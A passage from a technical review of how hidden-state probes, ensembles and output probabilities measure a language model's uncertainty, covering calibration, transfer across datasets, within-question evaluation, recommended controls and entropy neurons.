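The high scores also depend on leaving out ambiguous tokens. When Ahdritz and colleagues kept every token in the 2-to-3-bit band and split them by whether the large model's entropy was above or below 1 bit, the AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.83 and accuracy from 85% to 75%. For tokens close to the threshold, accuracy was about 50%.

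Another test looks for the same distinction in the small model's behaviour, without training a probe. It gives the model a prompt followed by one of the model's own candidate continuations, a document separator, and the prompt again. A model that lacks a fact should copy the candidate, while one that has learned that many continuations are possible should ignore it. The test tries several candidates and takes the lowest predictive entropy.

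On LLaMA 7B, this test reached an AUROC of 0.71 with labels from the 30B model and 0.68 with labels from the 65B model, compared with 0.56 for the original entropy. On three Pythia models it scored 0.53 or 0.54, no better than the original entropy. The LLaMA result suggests that some models respond differently to the two kinds of uncertainty, but the effect is weaker than the probe results and doesn't appear in every model family.

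Using a larger model as the standard of truth misses several things:

- If neither model has learned when a small village was founded, the label is "aleatoric", although the date is fixed.
- If the large model has memorised a passage, it will be confident even where many continuations are possible, and the label will be "epistemic".
- If the small model is confidently wrong, its entropy is below 2 bits and the token isn't in the dataset at all.
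- The labels apply to single tokens, so they don't capture uncertainty about the meaning of a whole answer.

### Measuring epistemic uncertainty with several models

An ensemble, a group of separately trained models, gives another measure. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) start by splitting the loss into the entropy of the true distribution and the KL divergence from that distribution to the model's, as in the artificial tasks. For a calibrated model, they identify the average divergence with epistemic uncertainty.

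Good calibration doesn't make this quantity small. A model that ignored the prompt and always assigned each word a probability equal to its overall frequency in the language would be perfectly calibrated, but it would miss all the information in the prompt about the next word.

The true distribution is unknown, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measure how much an ensemble of $S$ models disagrees. They average the models' log probabilities and rescale the result to sum to one:

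$$q^G(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} \log q_s(y)\Big)$$

The ensemble's *spread* is the average loss of its members minus the loss of this pooled prediction. For a single prompt, it equals $-\log Z$.

Suppose the next token is certain to be "Canberra", and two models give it probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, with the rest on "Sydney". Their losses are 0.105 and 0.693 nats, which average 0.399. This average is all epistemic uncertainty, because the next token is certain. Averaging the two predictions gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.75, for a loss of 0.288. The spread is the difference between 0.399 and 0.288, about 0.112 nats before rounding, or 28% of the models' epistemic uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this part visible and the remaining 0.288 nats invisible. If both models gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.6, the spread would be zero and all of their epistemic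 uncertainty would be invisible.

The mutual information between weights and prediction has the same blind spot, since it doesn't include errors that all plausible networks share.

In five families of open models, multiplying the number of parameters by ten reduced the spread by roughly 24% to 37%. The invisible part fell faster, so larger models had a larger visible share. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues extrapolated to a trillion parameters, their central estimates of the visible share were still only 17% to 33%. These estimates depend on the true entropy of text, which nobody has measured. Ensembles that save compute by sharing training also miss much of the spread, about 63% of it when two models share the first half of their training.

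Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also compared the spread with a probe modelled on that of Ahdritz and colleagues, using both to predict, for each prompt, the average KL divergence from a stronger model to the ensemble's members. The table gives $R^2$ for the largest models they tested in each family. A negative value means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

| Model family | Ensemble spread | One model's entropy | Probe of one model |
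|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.351 | 0.265 | 0.100 |
| DataDecide | 0.273 | 0.127 | −0.083 |
| Qwen | 0.536 | 0.096 | −1.349 |
| Delphi | 0.347 | 0.116 | −1.591 |

The probe did worst, but it learned from only 1,152 token positions in 36 passages, whereas Ahdritz and colleagues had more than 65,000 articles for training. It also needed one coefficient for every entry of the hidden state, while the spread and the entropy each needed only a slope and a constant. $R^2$ is also lower when predictions are on the wrong scale, even if they rank the prompts well. The comparison therefore shows that probes need a lot of data to estimate the size of a model's error, but it doesn't show that the hidden state lacks the information. The choice of target also gives the spread an advantage, because the target is the average error of the same models whose disagreement the spread measures.

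### What probes add to output probabilities

Probes are usually compared with the maximum softmax probability, the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer. This number requires no extra computation, and a probe can improve on it only by using information that the number leaves out.

How much a probe adds depends strongly on the model. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) compared the two on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, using about 100,000 questions for training and 14,000 for testing. The table gives AUROC for predicting whether the model's answer was correct.

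| Model | Maximum probability | Hidden states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.809 | 0.811 | +0.002 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.791 | 0.795 | +0.004 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.743 | 0.769 | +0.026 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.650 | 0.829 | +0.179 |

The hidden-state scores for Llama and Qwen3 are nearly the same, so the large gain on Qwen3 comes mostly from its poor output probabilities, not from an unusually informative hidden state. A regression on the probabilities of all four options would be a stricter baseline than the maximum probability alone, because it could also use the distribution among the rejected options.

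Dakhmouche and colleagues designed a more elaborate method, which predicts each layer's activity from the layer before and checks whether the pattern looks more like that of correct or incorrect answers. It barely outperformed the best regression on raw hidden states, with a gain of less than 0.001 for every model.

The gains were larger on open-ended trivia questions, where the probe read the model's internal activity as it answered and then judged its own answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.87 to 0.90 across the four models, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for semantic entropy. Kossen and colleagues had found that sampling did better than probes, but their probes read the hidden states of models that hadn't been asked to judge their own answers. The comparison with semantic entropy is uneven because the probe was trained on correctness labels, which semantic entropy doesn't use.

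A probe can also use the route by which the hidden state reached its final value. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, tracked the vector $m_\ell$ that the feed-forward network in layer $\ell$ adds to the residual stream, and the running sum $s_\ell = m_1 + \dots + m_\ell$. They described this path with eleven features, most of them angles or ratios of lengths. One of them, cumulative coherence, measures how direct the path is:

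$$\frac{\|s_\ell\|}{\sum_{k \le \ell}\|m_k\|}$$

For two additions of equal length, the value is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0.71 if they are at right angles and 0 if they point in opposite directions.

Two of the probe's eleven features are numerically identical, which leaves ten distinct ones. The probe uses each of these at every layer, both on its own and multiplied by the maximum probability. For a model with 32 layers, that makes 640 inputs, though a penalty in the regression removes many of them.

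Eusebi and colleagues tested nine models on five multiple-choice datasets. To compute their measure, AURC, they sorted answers from most to least confident, calculated the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and averaged these rates. If two of four answers are right, AURC is 0.21 when the right answers come first and 0.79 when they come last.

The probe beat the maximum probability on 41 of the 45 combinations of model and dataset. The gains were largest where the maximum probability did worst, as with Qwen3. For Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, AURC fell from 0.505 to 0.287, but for Qwen2.5-14B it fell only from 0.111 to 0.109. Without the maximum probability as an input, the probe still did better on 35 combinations, so the path contains information that the maximum probability does not.

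The features leave out some of what the full hidden states contain. On a summarisation task with Llama-3.1-8B, a small neural network trained on the hidden states of all layers reached an AURC of 0.130, compared with 0.211 for the trajectory probe. However, the trajectory probe matched or beat this network on 24 of the 45 combinations.

AURC depends only on the order of the scores, so the 41 wins are evidence of better ranking but not of calibration, despite the word "calibrated" in the paper's title. Dakhmouche and colleagues calibrate the probe's scores in a separate step, using isotonic regression to convert them into probabilities, so the calibration comes from the fitted readout.

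### Where a probe's calibration comes from

Bayes' rule shows what the hidden state contributes to a calibrated probability and what the training data contribute. If a share $\pi$ of the answers are correct, then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid h)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid h)} = \log\frac{P(h \mid \text{correct})}{P(h \mid \text{wrong})} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The first term on the right is the evidence in the hidden state. The second depends only on how often the model is correct on the data, and a logistic probe absorbs it into its constant $b$.

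Suppose a hidden state is four times as common among correct answers as among wrong ones. If half the answers in a dataset are correct, the calibrated probability that an answer with this hidden state is correct is 0.80. If 90% are correct, it is 0.97, and if only 10% are, it is 0.31. A probe fitted on one of these datasets will be miscalibrated on the others, even if the hidden state provides the same evidence in each.

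Eusebi and colleagues gave correct and wrong answers equal total weight in training, so their probe's raw outputs correspond to a dataset where half the answers are wrong. For a model that is usually correct, these outputs would overstate the chance of error unless corrected. Ahdritz and colleagues also trained their probes on balanced classes, so their outputs would need a similar correction on ordinary text.

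**Judging other models' answers.** In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) aimed for calibration in language models that compare two responses and pick the better one. Their probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the judge's output and predicts whether the verdict is correct. They trained it with the Brier loss on human preferences and questions with known answers, then tested it on two new benchmarks. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for one judge, Llama 70B.

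| Source of confidence | Known-answer questions from the training collection | JudgeBench (new) | RewardBench (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence the judge states | 0.131 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| Agreement among ten verdicts | 0.202 | 0.224 | 0.041 |
| Probe | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.067 |

On JudgeBench, the probe had the lowest ECE for all six judges in the main comparison. On RewardBench, the judges' stated confidence was better calibrated than the probe for all six. For one of them, the ECE was 0.007 for stated confidence and 0.190 for the probe.

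Radharapu and colleagues explain that RewardBench is easier than the comparisons the probe was trained on. The judges state high confidence everywhere, which happens to match their high accuracy on this benchmark. The probe's estimates were too low, as expected from the formula when $\pi$ rises and $b$ stays the same. Its good calibration on the training collection is therefore a property of the fitted probe.

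The judges also had to state their uncertainty before giving a verdict, so the hidden state at the last token can contain the stated confidence. Part of the probe's success may come from rescaling that confidence.

In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) studied probes trained only on easy questions. If a model answers nearly every training question correctly, a probe has few errors to learn from and becomes overconfident on harder questions. They simulated this situation with 1,000 easy questions, on which all three models scored above 90%.

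To improve a probe's calibration, researchers made a copy of the model less capable, either by training it to do worse on easy questions or by randomly switching off parts of its attention layers. They trained the probe on the copy's hidden states and then applied it to the original model. On difficult science questions, this probe was notably better calibrated than one trained on the original model, and it did only slightly worse on easy questions.

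Both probes used the same hidden states from the original model on the difficult questions, so the improvement in calibration came from the data used to fit the probe. But the hidden states must have contributed too, because a probe trained on a damaged copy could work on the original only if the two models' hidden states change in similar ways when an answer is likely to be wrong.

**Predicting confidence before the answer.** A hidden state usually predicts correctness better after the model has answered than before. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, tried to get some of this benefit without generating the answer. Kale trained a "teacher" probe to predict correctness from hidden states after the answer, then trained a second probe to predict the teacher's output from the hidden state before the answer. The table gives AUROC averaged over five open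 models.

| Task | Before the answer, trained on correctness | Before the answer, trained on the teacher | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

On factual recall, ECE fell as well, from 0.161 to 0.133, compared with 0.104 after the answer.

The distilled probe reads the same hidden states as the one trained directly on correctness, so its better calibration must come from its training. Distillation probably helps because the teacher's estimates are less noisy than labels of 0 and 1. For example, if the model answers 70% of a group of questions with similar hidden states correctly, the correctness labels have a variance of 0.21. A calibrated teacher might give estimates between 0.6 and 0.8, which also average 0.7 but have a variance of at most 0.01. Training on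 either kind of label moves the probe towards the same probability, but the teacher's estimates require fewer examples.

Kale also compared probes with the models' stated confidence. On factual and logical questions, the best probes had an ECE 0.17 to 0.20 lower. Some of that gain could come from fitting the probes, since the stated confidence went through no calibration step. The probes also raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.15 across the three tasks, which rescaling alone can't do. The hidden states therefore contain information about correctness that the stated confidence leaves out.

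*Between the Layers Lies the Truth* (Badash, Belinkov and Freiman, 2026) compares an ordinary probe of a model's hidden states with a method that measures how much those states differ between layers. The method applies a softmax to the entries of each layer's hidden state, computes the KL divergence between every pair of layers and passes the results to a set of decision trees. The softmax is only a convenient way to make layers comparable, since the entries of a hidden state don't represent probabilities.

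When training and test questions came from the same dataset, the ordinary probe ranked errors slightly better, by up to 1.8 points out of 100 on average. The layer comparison had the better Brier score, by up to 4.9 points, despite its slightly worse ranking, so it was probably better calibrated. Neither method had a separate calibration step, so isotonic regression might close the gap. Both methods used hidden states from the same models on the same questions, so the difference in calibration came from the readout. On datasets that neither method had trained on, the layer comparison's lead in Brier score grew to as much as 21 points.

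## What hidden-state probes are detecting

A high AUROC doesn't show which property of the hidden state a probe relies on. At least five properties could produce such a score. Each should cause the probe to fail on a different kind of example, so researchers can use a probe's errors to work out which property it relies on.

| What the probe might detect | Example | Where such a probe should fail |
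|---|---|---|
| The model's own uncertainty | Several answers seem about equally likely | Errors the model makes confidently |
| Question difficulty | The question needs many steps | Ranking several attempts at one question |
| Topic or format | The question is about law, or has four options | Datasets with other topics or formats |
| Familiarity of the subject | The name appeared often in training | Wrong answers about famous people |
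| Recall of a stored association | The name brings a particular city to the fore | Associations that lead to a wrong answer |

The explanations overlap. A model should be less certain about a person who rarely appeared in its training data, so an accurate measure of its uncertainty would also rise for unfamiliar names.

### Confident errors about familiar subjects

A model completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" may answer "Chicago". Obama does have ties to Chicago, but he was born in Honolulu. For "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", the model may answer "Portland" even though it has no stored facts to draw on. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls the first kind of error associated and the second unassociated, and tests which kind a probe can detect.

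They gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 such prompts, built from facts in the Wikidata database. For every wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output distribution changed. An error counted as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Some correct answers also fall below that average, so the unassociated group probably includes errors that relied partly on the name.

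The table gives AUROC for separating each kind of error from correct answers.

| Signal | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
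| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Popularity, measured by monthly Wikipedia page views, came within 0.06 to 0.08 of the best probe on unassociated errors, even though it requires no access to the model. These errors made up 94% of LLaMA's answers about the least popular subjects and 34% of those about the most popular, while associated errors rose from 1% to 14% of answers.

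Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether the result is true. This makes hidden states less useful for catching false statements, but it doesn't count against the idea that they represent uncertainty. When the model made associated errors, it put most of its probability on a few answers, just as it did when it was right. Even a perfect readout of its confidence would miss these errors, as it would miss common misconceptions. The probes' success on unassociated errors is harder to interpret, because they would succeed whether they were detecting uncertainty, unfamiliarity or missing recall.

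The AUROC of 0.69 on LLaMA's associated errors is still above chance, and a different probe might do better. This probe used only the last layer and 2,000 training examples, whereas Ahdritz and colleagues got better results from middle layers.

A fine-tuning experiment supports the probe results. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors. It then refused 82% of new questions of this kind, along with 28% of questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of questions it had answered correctly. Its refusals therefore didn't separate associated errors from correct answers.

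### Probes that fail on new tasks and work after retraining

A probe that relied on topic or format should do badly on a new dataset. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to measure how badly. They kept the number of training examples at 1,800 while making the training data less and less similar to the test data. The table gives prediction rejection ratios for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, where 0 is random and 1 is the best possible score.

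| Training data | Probe, middle layer | Probe, last layer | UHead | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Many other datasets | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.57 |

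The probability of the answer needs no training, so its score is the same in every row. The middle-layer probe beat it only when training and test questions came from the same dataset. UHead, the attention-based detector that transferred well between descriptions of cities, films and books, lost most of its advantage here. For long answers, the middle-layer probe's score fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12.

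The size of the drop depends partly on how the answers are scored. The figures above use an automatic score for factual consistency. When a language model judged the answers instead, the middle-layer probe kept 71% of its original ratio after training on several datasets from a different task, compared with 56% in the table.

To see what had gone wrong, Stacey and colleagues projected the hidden states for trivia questions onto the two directions that best predicted answer quality in the training data. Correct and incorrect answers partly separated when the training data came from the same dataset. The separation weakened when the training data came from many other datasets, and largely disappeared when it came from a different task. Yet linear probes performed well when trained and tested on the new data.

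A hidden state with two entries shows how both results can hold. Suppose errors on trivia questions raise the first entry, while errors in summaries raise the second. A probe trained on trivia puts all its weight on the first entry, so its AUROC on summaries is 0.5, no better than chance. A probe trained on summaries uses the second entry and perfectly separates correct summaries from incorrect ones. The hidden states contain information about errors in both tasks, but in different directions.

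Stacey and colleagues draw this conclusion about their own probes, and it is the best reading of the data. But the information that survives is about correctness, and it needn't be a single estimate of uncertainty that has moved to a new place. A probe retrained on new labels can pick up whatever predicts errors in the new task, which might be familiarity for trivia and length for summaries.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, did worse than guessing on HaluEval, with AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47. A probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, using a direction almost at right angles to the one learned from TruthfulQA. But this probe may rely on the wording of HaluEval's false answers. That wording probably also explains why first-layer attention entropy predicts errors on HaluEval.

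A direction can also reverse its meaning between layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on plain statements were nearly perfect on similar statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning they ranked almost every false negated statement above the true ones. This would happen if the early layers encode whether two things go together, since "Paris" and "France" also go together in the false sentence "Paris is not in France." Middle-layer probes handled negation well, which may be one reason they transfer better.

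Because of such reversals, an accuracy of 0.5 isn't always the right baseline for a transfer test. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on only the wording of "larger than" statements and tested it on "smaller than" statements, where its accuracy was 0.00. A published probe of Llama-2-70B had an accuracy of 0.55 on the same test, which is close to chance but far better than the wording-only classifier.

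### Many directions, or many shortcuts?

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained a separate linear probe for each of 16 datasets, covering facts, science, arithmetic, common sense and code. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probes predicted correctness on their own datasets with 58% to 76% accuracy. On most other datasets their accuracy was close to chance, and nearly all pairs of the probes' directions were almost at right angles. The main exceptions were factual questions and arithmetic word problems. With Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a probe trained on any of three arithmetic datasets also worked on the other two.

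Two probes whose directions are at right angles may still detect the same thing. If two entries of a hidden state always had the same value, one probe could use the first and another the second. Their directions would be perpendicular, but they would give every answer the same score. Noise from fitting thousands of coefficients also increases the angle between directions. Researchers can check for this by training two probes on separate halves of one dataset and measuring the angle between them.

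Poor transfer is better evidence, but accuracy can exaggerate how poor it is. A probe trained on easy questions may classify most answers to hard questions as correct and still rank them well. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (Ha and Vo, 2025) reports both accuracy and AUROC, which measures ranking. One of its probes, trained on trivia and tested on reading comprehension, had an accuracy of only 60% but an AUROC of 0.73. A probe trained on the reading questions had an AUROC of 0.80, so the trivia probe transferred much better than its accuracy suggests.

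Transfer failed more clearly between some of the multiple-choice datasets. The table gives AUROC for Llama2-7B. MMLU tests knowledge, RACE tests reading comprehension, and SWAG tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a scene.

| Trained on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on RACE | Tested on SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| RACE | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| SWAG | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.78 |

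All three datasets have single-letter answers, so the answer format can't explain why probes transfer between MMLU and RACE but not to SWAG. The pattern was weaker in Mistral-7B, where transfer to and from SWAG scored 0.64 to 0.66.

Cohen and colleagues interpret their directions as several types of uncertainty, and a model might well represent doubt about a sum differently from doubt about a date. But the probes would also point in different directions and fail to transfer if each dataset had its own shortcut. The three arithmetic datasets share a direction, which makes a purely dataset-specific shortcut less likely there, but they all contain similar word problems that could share a shortcut.

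Probes also transfer better when trained on several datasets at once, according to *The Confidence Manifold*, which found this in all five instruction-tuned models it tested. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found some directions that separate truth from falsehood in every domain it tested and others that do so in only one. If both kinds exist, training a probe on a single dataset does not favor the general kind, which would help explain why published transfer results conflict.

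How well a probe transfers also depends on its inputs. Stacey and colleagues got better transfer by averaging hidden states over the whole response than by using only the last token's. Ha and Vo added output probabilities and entropies to the hidden state, which usually helped but sometimes made transfer worse. In some of the failures, the probe put too little weight on these four or five added numbers relative to the 4,096 in the hidden state.

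### Two attempts at the same task

Changing the dataset changes the topic, format and difficulty at once. A cleaner test keeps the question the same and compares several attempts at it. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks that an AI agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second only once. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because all ten attempts get the same score.

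Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the overall score as a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of success-failure pairs in which both attempts come from the same task. In the example, 18 of the 100 pairs do, so $\lambda = 0.18$. The predictor scores 0.5 on those pairs and 0.988 on the rest, which gives an overall AUROC of 0.90. Most benchmarks have only one answer per question, so $\lambda = 0$ and even a very high AUROC includes no comparison between attempts at the same question.

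Ranking attempts at the same task is the stronger test because the attempts share a topic, format and difficulty, so the probe can't use these to tell them apart. Bulut applied this test to a published type of result, in which a probe predicts success from the first few tokens of a model's reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model made 256 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on four models, with 32 attempts per question and a probe applied 15% of the way through each attempt.

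| Test | AUROC across questions | AUROC within a question |
|---|---|---|
| Bulut, after four tokens | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| He and colleagues, school mathematics | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| He and colleagues, competition mathematics | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| He and colleagues, logic puzzles | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Bulut's within-problem figure comes from the 22 problems with enough successes and failures. It was indistinguishable from chance at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens. The success rate of a problem's *other* attempts predicted an attempt's outcome with an AUROC of 0.981 on the data that produced the 0.849 figure.

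Coding agents gave the same result. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues probed two models that had each attempted 500 software tasks ten times. Over the first ten turns, the probes averaged 0.513 and 0.509 within a task. The same procedure reached 1.000 on a feature that contained the outcome, so a weak method doesn't explain these scores. The hidden states also encoded almost perfectly which software project a task came from, so a probe had plenty of information about the task.

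Hidden states contain more information about an attempt's outcome later in the attempt. He et al. trained probes on pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same question and reached a within-question AUROC of 0.61 to 0.94 near the end. But by then the model has often worked out its answer, so the probe's score may reflect the answer more than the reasoning.

The model's output probabilities behave similarly. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four measures of certainty on five reasoning models. Every measure was better at identifying questions the model tends to get right than at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Information about difficulty appeared early in the response, while the weaker information about correctness was concentrated near the end.

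### Difficulty as part of confidence

A model may represent its uncertainty even if a probe scores 0.5 within a task. At the last token of the prompt, every attempt has the same hidden state because the model has processed the same input. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, its calibrated confidence at that point is 0.3 on every attempt, so no probe can rank the attempts. They differ only after random sampling picks different tokens. After four tokens, an attempt that will succeed may still differ little from one that won't.

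The early results therefore count against the claim that a probe detects an attempt going wrong, but it could still be detecting how likely the model is to succeed, which depends partly on the question's difficulty. It is still unclear whether the hidden state reflects difficulty for *this* model or difficulty in general, which a reader could judge from the question.

It is hard to tell whether a probe detects a task's general difficulty or the model's own chance of failing, because models tend to find the same tasks hard. Two coding models' success rates on 500 tasks had a correlation of 0.863. General difficulty is still useful for choosing which tasks to attempt. With a budget of 2 million tokens, one model solved 53 tasks when it took them in turn and about 167 when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ordered them by the other model's success rate and expected token use. Stopping bad attempts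 early would have been worthwhile only if a predictor could separate good from bad attempts at the same task with an AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

Researchers can test whether a probe relies on general features of the question by removing their effects. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicted whether a model's program would pass its tests before the model had written any of it. The AUROC was 0.881, and it fell only to 0.842 after the linear effect of prompt length was removed. Prompt length alone scored 0.657. These results rule out prompt length as the main explanation, but length captures only a little of a prompt's difficulty, which the probe may still be detecting.

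When studies control for more features of the question, less of a probe's performance can be attributed to the model's internal state. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) estimated how much of a detector's performance comes from the question alone and found that the model's own contribution was substantially smaller than earlier work had reported. Bulut predicted success on mathematics problems from their rated difficulty, topic and surface features, with an AUROC of 0.83. Adding fifteen internal signals from early in the attempt raised the AUROC to 0.85, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to +0.17, too wide to exclude a moderate effect.

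Removing features can also erase a real signal. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe identified types of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to chance after the effects of the source dataset, the number of answer options and the response length were removed. If each type of reasoning came from its own dataset, though, removing the effect of the dataset would also erase any real difference between the types. Only data that mix the types within a dataset could show whether the probe had detected such a difference.

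### Which failed attempts a probe misses

Even among wrong answers to hard mathematics problems, a probe's success depends on how the reasoning failed. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, restarted two Qwen3 models from many points along each failed attempt and counted how often they still reached the right answer. This gave three types of failure:

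- In a capability gap, the model almost never succeeds, even from the start.
- In a failure at one step, success is possible until that step and almost never afterwards.
- In a near miss, success remains possible throughout.

A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was correct had an AUROC of 0.81 and was well calibrated overall. But with a cutoff of 0.5, it labeled 81% of the larger model's failures at one step and 47% of its near misses as correct. It missed capability gaps about as often as it missed failures at one step.

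This is the opposite of what a probe for difficulty should do, since capability gaps are the hardest problems. It fits better with a probe for the model's own certainty. After a fatal step, the model may reach the same wrong answer every time, whereas in a near miss its continuations still vary. Subhnil and colleagues' data on success rates don't show whether this happens, because a model that fails repeatedly could also be giving many different wrong answers.

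A second probe used hidden states from the same layers but reversed the order. Its training labels for failed attempts were the success rates of the restarts. The first probe scored a failure at one step higher than a near miss 76% of the time, and the second only 40%. The two probes also differed in design, so the labels may not be the only cause. Still, the same hidden states can produce either ordering, depending on how the probe is trained.

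The first probe's advantage over a text-based classifier was also small. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.78 using eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked.

### Controls for a probe study

No single test separates all five explanations. A convincing study of whether a probe detects a model's own uncertainty needs several controls:

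1. Compare the probe with predictors that use only the question, including its wording, length, topic and the popularity of its subject.
2. Compare it with the model's output probabilities, on new datasets as well as familiar ones.
3. Collect several attempts per question and report AUROC within questions, with a confidence interval. Fix the point of measurement in tokens or turns, because "25% of the way through" depends on how long the attempt turns out to be. In one monitor that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt, this leak raised AUROC from 0.57 to 0.63.
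4. Test on related and unrelated tasks, then retrain the probe on each. If only the retrained probe works, the information is still there in another form.
5. Report ranking and calibration separately for confident errors and hesitant ones, since a good average can hide a high miss rate on one kind.
6. Check whether the probe predicts its own model's errors better than another model's errors on the same questions.
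7. Repeat the whole procedure with shuffled labels, which should give chance, and with a feature that contains the outcome, which should give a near-perfect score.

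## How a language model computes and uses its confidence

A probe can decode information that has no effect on the model's output. Suppose layer 20 writes a confidence estimate into one direction of the hidden state, but no later weight matrix responds to that direction. A linear probe could read the estimate perfectly, but deleting it wouldn't change the output. Something close to this happened in Pythia-410M, where removing the direction that tracked predictive entropy barely affected the model's calibration.

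Researchers have five main ways to edit a model and test whether it uses a signal:

- Steering adds a vector to the hidden state, usually the average difference between two groups of examples, such as confident and unconfident answers.
- Patching corrupts the input until a behaviour disappears, then restores the original hidden state at one token and layer to see whether the behaviour returns.
- Ablation replaces a hidden state, or the activity of one component, with an average over many examples.
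- Swapping replaces a hidden state with the one from a different example.
- Attention blocking sets chosen attention weights to zero, so that one token can't receive information from another.

Patching tests whether a hidden state is enough to produce a behaviour, while ablation tests whether the model needs it. The two tests can give different results. If two tokens hold copies of the same signal, restoring either copy brings the behaviour back, but erasing only one leaves the behaviour intact. An edit can also disrupt a model by creating a hidden state that never occurs in normal use, so careful researchers repeat the edit at a neighbouring token where it should have no effect.

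### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in a transformer's last layer change how confident its next-token prediction is without changing which token it predicts. A neuron here is one entry of the expanded vector inside a feed-forward network. When active, it adds a multiple of its own fixed output vector to the residual stream. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied a few "entropy neurons", which have unusually long output vectors but almost no direct effect on the logits. Their long output vectors are puzzling because training penalises large weights and should have shrunk any that do nothing.

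The explanation involves the final normalisation:

1. The unembedding matrix nearly ignores some directions. In GPT-2 Small, this is true of about a dozen of the 768 directions.
2. An entropy neuron writes almost entirely in those directions, so it makes the vector longer but hardly changes the logits directly.
3. The final normalisation divides the whole vector by a number that grows with its length. The part that the unembedding matrix responds to therefore shrinks.
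4. All the logits shrink by about the same factor, which spreads the probabilities more evenly.

Suppose the final vector has length 10 and produces logits of 2 and 0 for two possible tokens. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to it, in a direction that doesn't directly affect the logits. The total length is now 20, so normalisation halves the logits to 1 and 0.

| | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
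|---|---|---|---|
| Without the neuron | 2, 0 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.37 |
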